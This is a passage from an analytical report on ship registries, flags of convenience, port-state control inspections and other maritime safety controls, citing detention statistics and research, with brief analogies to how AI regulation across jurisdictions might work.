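### Bad flags or bad ships?

A register can have a poor accident record without making any ship less safe, because its ships may be older. Suppose that each year 6 in every 1,000 old ships sink, and 2 in every 1,000 new ones, whatever flag they fly (the figures are invented). If old ships make up 80 percent of one register and 20 percent of another, the first will lose 5.2 ships per 1,000 and the second 2.8. In this example, the difference in age alone makes the first register's loss rate nearly double the second's, which is close to the gap that O'Keefe found.

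Real registers do differ in this way. *15 Years of Shipping Accidents*, a review by Butt, Johnson and colleagues for the conservation group WWF, found that the ships lost in each year from 1997 to 2011 were on average more than 20 years old. General cargo ships, which often trade along busy coasts and make many port calls, accounted for 42 percent of the losses. Many national registers restrict the age of the ships they accept, so old cargo ships tend to end up in open registries. The review raises but does not settle the question of whether the worst flags neglect their duties or merely register older ships.

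Owners differ too, and this is harder to measure. Careless owners, who would have more accidents under any flag, may choose lenient ones. The opposite can also happen. Luo and colleagues found that owners from traditional maritime countries tended to register their better ships abroad. In that case, the raw gap could understate the harm lenient flags do.

Most of these comparisons do little to correct for such differences. O'Keefe compared loss rates for whole fleets, as did Li and Wonham. Alderton and Winchester counted only accidents to cargo ships, which removes some of the differences between fleets but not those in age or trade. Roberts and colleagues went furthest, testing how 12 factors affected the risk of sinking and of crew deaths. Cargo, trade and weather had the strongest effects, so what a ship carries and where it sails may explain much of the difference between flags. Even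 this analysis cannot separate the effect of a registry's supervision from the effect of the care an owner would have taken anyway.

Correcting for age can also hide part of a flag's effect on safety. If a lenient registry lets an owner keep trading a 30-year-old ship that a stricter one would have forced into a scrapyard, the registry is partly responsible for the ship's age, and a comparison of ships of the same age would miss that harm. The adjusted figure shows whether a given ship becomes more dangerous under a lenient flag, but finding out whether lenient flags increase the number of dangerous ships at sea would require knowing which ships would otherwise have been scrapped.

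Comparing the same ship before and after it changes flag would remove many of these differences, but not all, because an owner may change flag just as the ship is wearing out or just after cutting its maintenance budget.

Comparisons of AI incidents by country would have the same weakness. If reckless developers settled where the rules were mildest, those places would have more incidents even if the rules themselves made no difference. Lenient jurisdictions might also record a smaller share of their incidents, much as the nine flag states could not count the deaths on their ships.

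### The flags today

Recent figures by flag come mostly from port inspections. The table gives detentions as a share of inspections from 2023 to 2025 under two regional agreements. The figures for Europe and the North Atlantic are from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and those for Asia and the Pacific are from the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

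| Flag | Paris: detentions / inspections | Rate | Tokyo: detentions / inspections | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 276 / 6,319 | 4.4% | 476 / 13,683 | 3.5% |
| Panama | 338 / 5,731 | 5.9% | 1,198 / 26,416 | 4.5% |
| Marshall Islands | 167 / 5,166 | 3.2% | 262 / 9,862 | 2.7% |
| Malta | 101 / 3,637 | 2.8% | 84 / 2,824 | 3.0% |
| Bahamas | 40 / 1,604 | 2.5% | 53 / 2,029 | 2.6% |
| Greece | 15 / 544 | 2.8% | 15 / 635 | 2.4% |
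| Norway | 23 / 1,742 | 1.3% | 15 / 839 | 1.8% |
| Belize | 35 / 259 | 13.5% | 253 / 2,666 | 9.5% |
| Togo | 28 / 213 | 13.1% | 99 / 471 | 21.0% |
| Tanzania | 59 / 205 | 28.8% | 57 / 279 | 20.4% |
| Cameroon | 44 / 138 | 31.9% | 52 / 218 | 23.9% |

Malta and the Bahamas are now about level with Greece. The largest open registries are on the white list, the best of the three Paris MoU categories. The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU "White List"* (2026) reports that Panama rejoined the list in July 2026 after several years on the grey list.

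A flag can be on the white list even if its ships are detained more often than average. The list requires a detention rate reliably below 7 percent, and the average for all ships in the region was 4.18 percent in 2025, according to the Paris MoU. Panama's rate is about 40 percent above that average, and Liberia's is slightly above it.

The ten flags on the Paris black list accounted for about 5 percent of inspections among the listed flags, but 20 percent of detentions. Most detained ships, however, came from other registries. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands accounted for 40 percent of the detentions because they have so many ships.

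American inspectors detain far fewer ships. The U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) records 8,999 examinations and 77 detentions in 2025, a detention rate of 0.85 percent. Container News' *BMA records near-record Port State Control performance in 2025* reports a three-year average of about 0.56 percent for the Bahamas. According to a registry announcement in India Shipping News' *Republic of the Marshall Islands achieves 22 Consecutive Years of QUALSHIP 21*, the Marshall Islands is the only one of the three largest registries that currently qualifies for QUALSHIP 21, the Coast Guard's scheme for high-quality flags.

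The U.S. Coast Guard also publishes a list of flags whose ships it selects for extra examinations. The version available in early 2026 put Belize, Bolivia and Comoros in the high-risk group, along with Italy and South Korea. Flags are placed in this group if, by the Coast Guard's count, more than 2 percent of their ships were detained over three years. Yet South Korea's rate was only 1.3 percent in Asia, and Italy's was 1.7 percent in Europe. A flag's detention rate evidently depends on which of its ships visit a region and who inspects them.

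### Is the label obsolete?

The shipping industry argues that these results make the term "flag of convenience" meaningless. In *When assessing the quality of a flag State's performance* (2026), the International Chamber of Shipping calls the term pejorative and the distinction between open and traditional registers arbitrary. It accepts that open registries raised serious concerns in the 1990s, but says that IMO has since begun auditing its member states and that port inspectors have become better at targeting ships from weak flags.

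The International Chamber of Shipping's main evidence is its own *Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table 2025 2026* (2026), in which the largest open registries have almost no negative marks. MarineLink reports that the ten largest flags, all of which score this well, cover about 70 percent of the world's merchant fleet. But several of the table's marks come from the Paris, Tokyo and American inspection results, so the table adds little independent support to them.

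Inspection results also measure compliance with the rules, not accidents, and one can change without the other. O'Keefe notes that Canadian inspectors kept detaining about 11 percent of ships for six years, while the accident rate for foreign ships in Canadian waters fell by 51 percent between 1991 and 2000. China's dispute with Panama suggests that politics can affect detentions too, although The Maritime Executive reports that China said the Panamanian ships it detained had been in accidents with fishing boats.

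The ITF defines a flag of convenience by ownership, so good inspection results do not settle the question for the unions. A ship sails under one if its real owners are in another country, however well they maintain it. By 2011 the ITF's list even included the French and German second registers. The ITF also objects that some flag states do not exercise effective jurisdiction over their ships, and that the system puts "anonymity over accountability". An inspector can find a broken lifeboat without learning who owns the ship, so a clean inspection does not resolve that complaint.

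Winchester, a researcher at Cardiff University's Seafarers International Research Centre who wrote the *Flag State Audit 2003* with Alderton, argued that regulation ultimately loses when registries compete for shipowners. "In this market for flags, the profit motive and effective regulation compete," Winchester said. Winchester was criticizing registries' incentives, and the criticism predates two decades of better inspection results. Butt and colleagues are closer to the industry's position. They think that calling every open registry a "flag of convenience" causes confusion, and would prefer to single out the states that demonstrably fail in their duties.

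The industry is right that the label "flag of convenience" is a poor guide to whether a particular ship is safe, but it does give some information about who owns the ship and who can hold its owners to account.

### Race, split or recovery?

Ship losses fell worldwide as owners moved to flags of convenience. Between 1985 and 1999, the share of world tonnage under these flags rose from 28 to 51 percent, according to O'Keefe. Over the same period, annual losses worldwide fell from 4.0 to 2.3 per 1,000 ships, and the loss rate for flags of convenience fell by almost 54 percent. There is no sign in these figures that competition between registries led to an overall race to the bottom in safety. But better technology could have masked some of the harm, so safety might have improved faster without flags of convenience.

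Inspection results suggest a market split between large registries that are mostly respectable and a group of small ones that are much worse. Accidents show the same split. In 2011 Liberia lost one of its 3,030 ships and Japan lost 10 of 5,619, while Cambodia lost 7 of only 591, according to Butt and colleagues. One year's losses are too few for a precise ranking, but Cambodia's rate was more than six times Japan's.

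Some registries have also recovered. Malta and Cyprus had among the worst loss rates of the 1980s and 1990s, and both are now on the Paris white list. Outside pressure is a plausible cause, because joining the European Union in 2004 brought their registries under its maritime rules. It is less clear that open registries as a whole declined first. Roberts and colleagues found that accident rates in the older ones fell from 1970 onward, and these studies contain no comparable figures from before shipowners moved there.

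The worst part of the market has survived these recoveries, partly because new registries replace the old ones. Honduras, which had one of the worst records in O'Keefe's data, accounted for only four of the Tokyo MOU's inspections from 2023 to 2025, and Cambodia for none. But inspections of ships under the flag of São Tomé and Príncipe rose from 17 in 2023 to 140 in 2025, when about a fifth led to detention. Inspections of Gambian-flagged ships rose from none to 53, with 17 detentions. The Tokyo MOU also found that ships claiming the flags of Aruba, Eswatini, Malawi and Sint Maarten had fraudulent registrations, so there is no flag state to put pressure on.

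## How does port-state control work, and did it make ships safer?

A port can detain a ship whatever flag it flies, even a fraudulent one. SOLAS has provided for inspections of foreign ships since its 1929 version. But *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017) notes that inspections became regular only when neighbouring countries began to organise them together, after a series of disasters that began with the *Amoco Cadiz*.

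### The Paris agreement

Eight north European states signed a first agreement in The Hague in 1978. The *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off France the same year, and public outcry led governments to negotiate a broader agreement covering safety, pollution and the crew's living and working conditions. Fourteen countries signed it in Paris in January 1982, according to *Paris Memorandum of Understanding*, a summary by IAPH, the world ports' association. The Paris MoU now has 28 members, including Canada, though Russia's membership has been suspended since 2022.

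A memorandum of understanding is an agreement between administrations, not a treaty, so it does not legally bind them. However, a European Union directive makes the Paris MoU's terms binding on EU members. Other regions copied the Paris model in the 1990s. The Tokyo MoU carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025, according to Worldports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, more than twice the Paris MoU's 16,474.

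### From risk profile to ban

A shared database gives every ship a risk profile, which determines how soon inspectors return. The ship scores points for its type, for being more than 12 years old, and for the records of its flag, classification society and operating company. Its own inspections and detentions over the past 36 months also count. A ship with five or more points is high-risk.

| Risk profile | Inspectors may return after | Inspectors must return after |
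|---|---|---|
| High | 5 months | 6 months |
| Standard | 10 months | 12 months |
| Low | 24 months | 36 months |

*The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* commits its members to inspect every ship that calls at their ports after the ship's inspection window has closed. Some events trigger an extra inspection sooner, such as erratic navigation or suspension by the ship's classification society. Pilots and port authorities must also report anything that looks unsafe.

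An initial inspection covers the ship's certificates, its general condition and any defects left over from the last visit. If the officer finds clear grounds for concern, they carry out a more detailed inspection. A third type, the expanded inspection, covers 14 risk areas. Graziano and colleagues studied 32,206 inspections by 25 European countries in 2014 and 2015, and found that 31 percent were initial, 54 percent more detailed and 15 percent expanded.

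Most defects do not stop a ship from sailing. In 2025 officers found defects in 60 percent of inspections but detained the ship in only 4.2 percent, according to the Paris MoU. Fire safety accounted for about 17 percent of the defects, more than any other category.

A port may let a detained ship sail to a repair yard. Italian inspectors detained the *Lira*, a cargo ship built in 1985, at Olbia in Sardinia, and let it leave on 3 October 2026 on condition that it went straight to a yard in Piraeus. By 15 October it had not arrived, and the Paris MoU barred it from every member's ports (The Maritime Executive's *Aging Freighter Banned From European Ports for Skipping Yard Date* (2026)). Repeated detentions can also lead to a ban, which may become permanent. Bans are rare, with 19 in 2025 and between 21 and 34 a year from 2016 to 2019.

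The Paris MoU publishes each ship's inspection results. Insurers and the companies that hire ships can look them up, so a bad inspection can also lose the owner business.

### No more favourable treatment

Under section 2.4 of the Paris agreement, ships from countries that have not joined a convention get "no more favourable treatment" than other ships (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 1996). For instance, many countries have not joined Annex VI of MARPOL, which limits air pollution from ships, but their ships must still meet its requirements to pass an inspection (Ship Inspection, *What is the “no more favourable treatment” rule?*).

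A port state can inspect a foreign ship without the flag state's consent, because the owner chose to send the ship to that port. A market-access rule for AI would likewise bind a foreign developer without its home country's consent.

However, Section 2.3 limits the clause to conventions that are in force and that the port state has itself joined. An owner could therefore still avoid an unpopular convention by trading only between countries that have not joined it.

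Dick Welsh, director of the Isle of Man Ship Registry, calls the principle the "absolute building block to safe shipping" in SuperyachtNews' *No more favourable treatment*. His registry is on the Paris white list and has a commercial reason to like the principle, because it stops laxer rivals from offering owners an exemption.

### White, grey and black flags

The Paris MoU sorts flags into three lists by their detentions over three years, provided that inspectors have made at least 30 inspections of their ships. Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) gives two limits for a flag with N inspections:

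black-to-grey limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

grey-to-white limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))

Here p is 0.07, the Paris MoU's benchmark detention rate, and z is 1.645, for 95 percent certainty. The formula tests whether a flag's detention rate is too far from 7 percent to be due to chance.

For a flag with 100 inspections, Np is 7 and the square root is about 2.55. Multiplying that by 1.645 gives 4.2, so the limits are 11.7 and 2.3. The flag is on the white list if it has two detentions or fewer, and on the black list if it has twelve or more. To grade the black list, the Paris MoU raises p by three percentage points at a time and repeats the calculation.

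| Detentions in 100 inspections | List |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | White |
| 3–11 | Grey |
| 12–15 | Black, medium risk |
| 16–19 | Black, medium to high risk |
| 20–22 | Black, high risk |
| 23 or more | Black, very high risk |

The white list allows a higher detention rate for flags with more inspections, because luck matters less in a large sample. A flag with 1,000 inspections can have up to 56 detentions, or 5.6 percent, and still be on the list. Panama was on the grey list until mid-2026 because it had 390 detentions in 5,854 inspections, 13 more than the white limit (Paris MoU's *Grey List* (2025)). It moved to the white list with a rate of 5.9 percent over the next three-year period, but a flag with the same rate and only 100 inspections would have been on the grey list.

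Officers choose which ships to inspect by risk, but the formula assumes they pick at random. They board a flag's worst ships most often, so its detention rate probably overstates the share of its fleet that is substandard. The list also feeds into the risk profiles, so a flag with a bad record gets more inspections. This helps inspectors catch substandard ships but makes the list a less reliable measure of flags. The Paris MoU plans to introduce a new method in July 2027.

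### Do inspections prevent accidents?

Inspected ships have more accidents than uninspected ones. Heij and Knapp, in *Predictive power of inspection outcomes for future shipping accidents* (2018), compiled 376,508 yearly records of ships between 2010 and mid-2015. Among ships inspected in the previous year, 8.0 percent had an accident, compared with 3.0 percent of the rest. Heij and Knapp treat this as a sign that inspectors pick risky ships. Minor accidents may also be more likely to be recorded in regions with active inspectors. Inspected ships did slightly better only on total losses, at 0.16 percent against 0.19 percent.

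Inspectors go back most often to the ships that worry them, and any study of whether inspections work has to account for this selection. *Analysis of the Maritime Inspection Regimes* (Knapp and Franses, 2006) linked about 183,000 port inspections to 11,700 casualties. It found that inspectors boarded certain ships very frequently, and that heavy inspection could be associated with a higher risk of a casualty. Because of the selection, this association is not evidence that inspections cause accidents.

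Knapp (2007), in *The Econometrics of Maritime Safety*, fitted regression models to much the same data and found that inspections measurably affected the probability of very serious casualties, but not of serious or less serious ones. One possible reason is that records of smaller accidents are incomplete, which makes any effect harder to detect. Another is that much of what inspectors check, such as fire doors and lifeboats, does little to prevent an accident but can stop it from becoming a disaster.

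Knapp and Franses' *Econometric analysis to differentiate effects of various ship safety inspections* (2008) matched ships that had casualties with similar ships that did not. The data covered 25,836 ships, of which 3,956 had had a casualty. Because inspectors had boarded all of these ships at some point, the method is better at comparing kinds of inspection than at comparing inspection with none.

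Inspections reduced risk more in South America, the Indian Ocean and Australia than in northern Europe, North America or the Caribbean. Knapp and Franses blame poor coordination, because inspectors from several regions may visit the same ship in a short time and the later visits add little. If this is right, moving some inspections to ships not inspected recently would improve safety at no extra cost.

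The time between inspections mostly made no significant difference to the risk of a casualty, and neither did detention, which is port-state control's main sanction. The detention result is compatible with the sanction working well or not working at all, because detained ships usually start in worse condition than others. If repairs brought a detained ship up to the standard of a similar ship that was not detained, the two would have similar accident rates afterwards, and the model would show no effect.

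### What an inspection is worth

In *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections*, Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij (2011) estimated how much money inspections save by reducing the risk of losing a ship. They combined data on more than half a million ship arrivals with insured values for ships, their cargo and their liabilities to others. An inspection saved between $70,000 and $190,000 on average, depending on the type of ship.

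The median saving was only $20,000 to $45,000, so most inspections are worth much less than the average, and a minority, especially of older and larger ships, are worth far more.

The averages are also partly upper bounds, since an insured value is the most an insurer might have to pay. The choice of insured value greatly affects how plausible a estimated saving is. To save $100,000 on a ship and cargo insured for $50 million (both figures are invented), an inspection would have to cut the chance of a total loss by 0.2 percentage points, roughly the entire yearly risk for an average ship in the 2010–2015 data. If liability cover brings the insured value to $500 million, a cut of 0.02 points is enough, which is much easier to believe.

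Knapp (2020), in *Quantification and analysis of risk exposure in the maritime industry*, estimates that inspections prevent yearly costs equal to 25 to 40 percent of the global value at risk. The pandemic reduced the number of inspections, which Knapp estimates lowered the prevented costs by 6 to 11 percent. This second figure seems to be a projection from the estimated effect of inspections, not a count of additional accidents.

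The pandemic could provide a more direct test. Inspections in the Paris region fell by 27 percent, from 17,918 in 2019 to 13,169 in 2020. Many ships missed an inspection for reasons unrelated to their condition, so researchers could check whether those ships later had more accidents than similar ships that inspectors boarded.

### Do ships improve between inspections?

Defects are much more common than accidents, so researchers can study them with less data. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) used 4,080 Swedish records from 1996 to 2001. In 874 cases where inspectors returned to the same ship, they reported 63 percent fewer defects the second time.

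Some of this improvement must be real, because owners have to repair at least the worst defects. But a ship's results also vary by chance, and inspectors tend to return sooner after a bad one. Suppose a ship's condition never changes, but inspectors find two defects on half of all visits and eight on the other half (these figures are also invented). If they return only after finding eight, they will find five on average the next time, an apparent improvement of 38 percent.

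The sample also leaves out ships that did not return to Sweden, including any whose owners responded to a bad inspection by scrapping them or sending them elsewhere. Scrapping a dangerous ship improves safety in a way the 63 percent figure does not count, but sending it to a more lenient region only moves the danger there.

### Do defects predict accidents?

A reduction in defects matters for safety only if defects have something to do with accidents. The 2018 paper by Heij and Knapp tested this. It sorted more than 500 defect codes into eight groups, such as crew qualifications, fatigue and safety management, and combined them into a single score, X. It then estimated the chance of an accident in the next year as

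P = exp(a + bX) / [1 + exp(a + bX)]

where a positive b means that ships with more defects have more accidents. Ships with above-average scores were about six times as likely to become total losses as those with below-average scores. Their risk was about twice as high for very serious accidents, 1.5 times for serious ones and 1.3 times for less serious ones.

Some of this comes from factors that inspectors already know, such as a ship's age. With 35 variables in the model, including age, size, flag and owner, the estimated effect of defects on total losses and very serious accidents fell by about half. The remaining effect reflects information that inspectors could have got only by going aboard.

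The number of defects is a poor guide to risk across different types of ship. Passenger ships had fewer defects on average than general cargo ships (4.3 compared with 5.8), but about three times the rate of very serious accidents.

The paper also estimates the benefit of repairs. If a ship has one defect in each of the eight groups and the next inspection finds none, its predicted risk of a serious or worse accident falls from 6.2 to 3.2 percent a year. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because defects may be a symptom of a careless owner as well as a cause of accidents, and repairing them to get out of port does not make the owner more careful.

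Insurers have found a similar pattern with detentions. According to the shipping newspaper TradeWinds, 2018 research by the Nordic Association of Marine Insurers found that ships under 10,000 gross tons were seven to nine times as likely to become total losses if they had been detained in the previous three years. Detention is therefore a useful warning for insurers, though the comparison cannot show whether it reduced the risk.

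### Inspectors judge differently

The same ship may pass in one port and fail in another. In the European data that Graziano and colleagues studied, one country detained 11.8 percent of the ships it inspected and two detained none. The share of inspections that found any defect varied by country from 20 to 69 percent.

Some countries receive worse ships, but this does not explain all of the difference in detention rates. After adjusting for the type of inspection and each ship's type, age and flag, Graziano and colleagues found a gap of about 11 percentage points in the chance of detention between the strictest and most lenient countries. That is large compared with the average detention rate of 3.4 percent. The gap existed even though all these countries were applying the same binding EU rules or had agreed to follow them.

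The size of the inspection team may be part of the explanation. Inspectors working alone detained 1.7 percent of ships, pairs 4.3 percent and larger teams 13.8 percent. The pattern remained after adjusting for the ships' characteristics. Larger teams can examine more of a ship in the same time, but authorities may also send them to ships they already suspect. Team size cannot be the only factor, because the country that sent the largest teams to ordinary inspections had the lowest adjusted detention rate.

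Inspectors' professional backgrounds mattered much less. Architects and engineers were only about one percentage point more likely to take part in a detention than former deck officers were.

These differences can encourage operators to choose ports with easier inspections, a practice called "port-shopping". They also distort the risk profiles, because a clean record from a lenient port counts for as much as one from a strict port. *Contribution of PSC authorities to ship accident prevention* (2021) proposes weighting each defect by the rigor of the authority that recorded it. Governments that pooled their safety tests of AI models would face the same problem, and could check for it by having several testers examine the same model.

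Differences between regions are larger still. In 2023, detention rates ranged from more than 4 percent under the Tokyo MOU to 0.61 percent under the Latin American agreement, TradeWinds reports. Some regions do not use risk profiles and aim to inspect as few as 10 percent of the ships from each flag each year.

### The ships that inspectors miss

More than 70 percent of the ships involved in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not had a port-state inspection in the same year, according to research that Knapp and a colleague published through Erasmus University. TradeWinds presents this as evidence of poor targeting, but that is hard to judge without knowing what share of all ships went uninspected. In the 2010–2015 data, about 66 percent of all ships had gone without an inspection in the previous year, and those ships had roughly 60 percent of the very serious accidents. The pandemic also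 reduced inspections in 2020. Poor targeting therefore explains only part of the 70 percent figure.

Knapp's research is better evidence that targeting could improve. It covers 790,000 inspections, 50,000 incidents and more than 130,000 ships, and suggests that a better model could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss. An earlier study of over 400,000 ship arrivals (Heij, Bijwaard and Knapp, 2011) also found considerable potential to improve safety if ports considered the risk of casualties more explicitly.

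Knapp thinks that port authorities give too much weight to flags and past detentions. "Flags are not really important in predicting future risks," Knapp told TradeWinds. The best predictors included the ship's size and age, and how long its real owner had been in business. This is compatible with the large differences in accident rates between flags, since some flags have much older ships.

Past detentions are a harder case, because the Nordic insurers found that ships that had been detained had a much higher risk of total loss. *Shipping inspections, detentions, and incidents* (Heij and Knapp, 2020) suggests concentrating, as a compromise, on ships with relatively high risks of both detention and an incident. Ships likely to fail an inspection are not always likely to have an accident, and an authority that judges its inspectors by detentions will tend to look for ships likely to fail.

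The Paris MoU warns that some substandard ships avoid inspection by passing through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port. Its members are also preparing guidance on the growing number of ships with fraudulent registrations and certificates, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026).

Strict ports may also push unsafe ships towards other regions. Knapp says that better-regulated areas such as Europe and the United States force out some of the riskiest ships, which end up in the Indian Ocean. In that case, Europe's coasts become safer, but the world's accident rate may barely change. Studies that use data from one region cannot detect this shift.

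### Changing flag or class to avoid inspection

A ship's flag and classification society count towards its risk profile, so an owner could try to reduce inspections by changing them. Cariou and Wolff tested this in *Do Port State Control inspections influence flag- and class-hopping phenomena in shipping?*, using six years of inspections of 7,500 ships. They estimated the two changes together, since owners may decide on both at once. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change either one, as were ships that had done so before.

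This fits with Vuillemey's finding that shipping groups were more likely to move a ship to a new subsidiary just after a detention. But bad ships may change flag or classification society for other reasons. A registry that wants to stay on the white list may expel them, as Panama did when it stopped accepting older tankers and bulk carriers, and a classification society may drop a ship that fails its surveys. The *Lira* went from Panama's flag to Tanzania's, which the Paris MoU rates as very high risk. That change would have brought more inspections, so it is unlikely that the motive was to avoid them.

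The risk profile limits what an owner can gain by changing flag. A new flag removes the old flag's points, but the ship's own inspections and detentions from the past 36 months still count. Changing the operating company as well would remove more points. An AI regulator could copy this by attaching safety records to a model and the people who built it, as well as to the company that currently owns it.

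### What detention rates can show

Port authorities often cite falling detention rates as a sign of success. The Tokyo MOU's annual report says that the region's falling casualty rate, and its strong correlation with the detention rate, have "proved" the value of the MOU's work. But two figures that fall over the same years will usually be correlated, whether or not one affects the other. O'Keefe found that in Canada the accident rate for foreign ships fell by half while the detention rate hardly changed.

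Better targeting can also hide an improvement in the ships. Suppose 10 percent of ships are bad enough to detain. If inspectors board ships at random, the detention rate is 10 percent. If better targeting doubles the share of boarded ships that are bad, the rate rises to 20 percent, although no ship has got worse. If owners respond by repairing half of the bad ships, the rate returns to about 10 percent, where it started, even though there are now half as many bad ships.

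Recent figures from Europe are just as hard to interpret. The Paris MoU detention rate fell from about 3.9 percent in 2016 and 2017 to 2.9 percent in 2020, then rose to 4.2 percent in 2025. The Paris MoU regards the rise as a possible sign of declining standards, but found no particular type of defect that explained it.

The trend in detentions also depends on the starting year. The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet* reports that detentions rose about 70 percent over five years. In the Paris region, they rose 78 percent between 2020 and 2025, from 387 to 688. But 2020 was the first year of the pandemic, and the 2025 total was slightly below the totals for 2016 and 2017.

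Accident records would give a better answer, especially if researchers compared ships on either side of the threshold for more frequent inspection. A ship that scores five points is due for inspection every six months, while a very similar ship that scores four may wait a year. If ships that scored five went on to have fewer accidents than ships that scored four, more frequent inspection would be the most likely reason.

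## Which other controls reached ships under lenient flags, and where did they fail?

Port inspectors can detain only the ships that call at their ports. Insurers, classification societies, cargo owners and large markets can also put pressure on an owner, whatever the flag, because they control things a ship needs to earn money. For decades these controls covered most of the world's tankers, but they do not cover the hundreds of old tankers that now carry sanctioned Russian and Iranian oil.

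### Insurers and classification societies

A large merchant ship needs liability insurance and a class certificate to trade normally. Port inspectors check for proof of insurance. P&I clubs generally insure a ship only while it stays in class with a society they approve, and banks want to see proof of both before they lend. An owner who loses the class certificate may therefore lose the insurance and the loan.

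However, the owner chooses the classification society, pays its fees and can move to another one. Suppose a surveyor orders $2 million of steel repairs, and a more lenient society would accept $500,000 of work (the figures are invented). If the owner switches, it saves $1.5 million and the stricter society loses a customer. The people whose coast a wreck would pollute are not customers of either society.

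The owner may still prefer the strict society if others trust its certificates more. If the ship earns $6 million a year, and charterers would pay 30 percent less for it with the lenient society's certificate, switching would cost the owner $1.8 million a year. A society therefore has a reason to be strict as long as insurers, ports and charterers care which society a ship uses. The Paris MoU, for example, counts the society's record towards a ship's risk profile.

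Rules can also limit how much classification societies compete on leniency. IACS members have agreed that when a ship moves from one member to another, its survey records and outstanding repair requirements move with it. A review by the US National Academies describes a 1992 IMO rule under which surveys of single-hull tankers become stricter as the ships age. But the IACS agreement does not bind societies outside it, and Cariou and Wolff found that ships in poor condition were more likely to change classification society.

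The conflict of interest is weaker in a P&I club, because members pay for one another's accidents and so lose money if the club admits a careless owner. It is more serious when an owner wants insurance only to satisfy port inspectors. A policy from an insurer that will never pay claims may be cheaper and look much the same on paper.

In April 2026, governments at IMO's legal committee discussed a case in which a ship sank and claimants could not enforce its insurance. LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's register, reports in its *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026) that some registries lack the capacity to assess insurers properly. The committee was nevertheless wary of a global list of reputable insurers, partly because it might restrict competition. The committee also heard that there were a record 409 new cases of owners abandoning their crews in 2025, many on ships without the insurance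 that a treaty requires for abandonment.

Registries will soon have many more insurers to check. A treaty on hazardous cargoes, expected to take effect in November 2027, will require an estimated 65,000 ships to have insurance certificates.

### Cargo owners

Oil companies, mining companies and other large charterers often vet a ship before they hire it. According to the National Academies, they look at inspection results, the ship's flag history, and who owns and manages it. Charterers put more emphasis on safety after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Oil companies share their tanker inspection reports through a database called SIRE, so one inspection can serve many companies, and each decides for itself whether to accept the ship. The mining companies BHP and Rio Tinto founded RightShip in 2001 to vet bulk carriers.

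Vetting avoids the classification societies' main conflict of interest, because the company hiring the ship decides whether it is good enough. But that company may also want a cheap ship quickly. Total had vetted the *Erika* before hiring it for the voyage on which it sank in 1999. French courts eventually held Total liable, along with RINA, the classification society that had certified the ship. The international convention on oil spills normally protects charterers from such claims, which gives them less reason to vet carefully.

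Vetting also misses much of world shipping. It works best when the customers are a few large companies that fill whole ships and have reputations to protect. A general cargo ship may carry goods for dozens of small customers, none of whom has much reason to inspect it. This may help explain why general cargo ships made up so many of the losses that Butt and colleagues counted, although the ships' age also played a part.

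It is hard to tell how many accidents vetting has prevented because, as the National Academies point out, port inspections, class surveys and vetting all became stricter after 1990, just as the first double-hull tankers were entering service. Vetting and port inspection may also duplicate each other. If Knapp and Franses are right that repeated inspections by different port authorities add little, a port probably gains little from inspecting a tanker that several oil companies have just checked.

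### Entry to a large market

A double hull puts a second steel wall between the oil and the sea, so a minor collision or grounding need not cause a spill. The Oil Pollution Act required double hulls on large tankers ordered after 30 June 1990 if they used American ports, and it began phasing out existing single-hull tankers in 1995. The United States proposed an international requirement to IMO in November 1990, and IMO's members adopted one in March 1992. It applied to ships ordered from July 1993 and allowed other designs that protected equally well against spills.

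The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) explains that the American law only barred single-hull tankers from American trade, whereas the IMO rule forced owners to convert or retire them. Under the American law alone, an owner could have moved an old tanker to another country's coast, which gave other coastal countries a good reason to want an international rule, apart from any pressure from Washington. The American rule remained stricter in some respects, with an age limit of 25 years compared with the IMO's 30.

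Charterers alone would probably not have brought about this change. In the mid-1990s the National Research Council saw no sign that they paid more for double-hull tankers. Tanker owners could hardly afford new ships of any kind, because freight rates from 1992 to 1995 averaged only about 60 percent of the level needed to cover running costs and a 10 percent return on capital.

The United States had used its influence in a similar way in the 1970s. It proposed double hulls then too, and other governments agreed to cheaper anti-pollution equipment largely to avoid them (Mitchell 1995, *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*). The United States replaced Britain as the leading campaigner for stricter rules, with stronger preferences and far more power to influence others (Mitchell 1993, *Intentional Oil Pollution*).

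### Rules on equipment

The cheaper equipment was meant to stop tankers dumping oil on purpose. After delivering a cargo, a tanker would fill some of its tanks with sea water as ballast and wash out the others, then discharge the oily water before reaching port. About 0.4 percent of the cargo clung to the tanks, about 400 tons on an average voyage. Tankers discharged a million tons or more of oil this way each year, about twice as much as they spilled in accidents.

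One set of rules limited what a captain could discharge. Within 50 miles of the coast, the discharge could leave no visible trace of oil. Farther out, it could not exceed 60 litres per mile. The total for the voyage could not exceed 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity, which is less than 7 tons for a tanker that carries 100,000 tons and has about 400 tons of residue. Governments relied on aircraft and naval patrols to catch offenders near the coast or above the 60-litre limit, and the flag state decided whether to prosecute violations of that limit. Inspectors in oil-exporting ports could also catch a ship that arrived with suspiciously clean tanks.

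The other set of rules required equipment. Large tankers built after 1982 had to have both separate ballast tanks and a system for washing cargo tanks with crude oil instead of sea water. Those built before 1980 needed only one of the two.

*Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) found that compliance was "dramatically higher" with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits, even though the equipment cost owners more. Separate ballast tanks added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to each voyage, while careful handling to limit discharges could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Both sets of rules applied to the same countries over the same period, so differences between countries cannot explain the gap.

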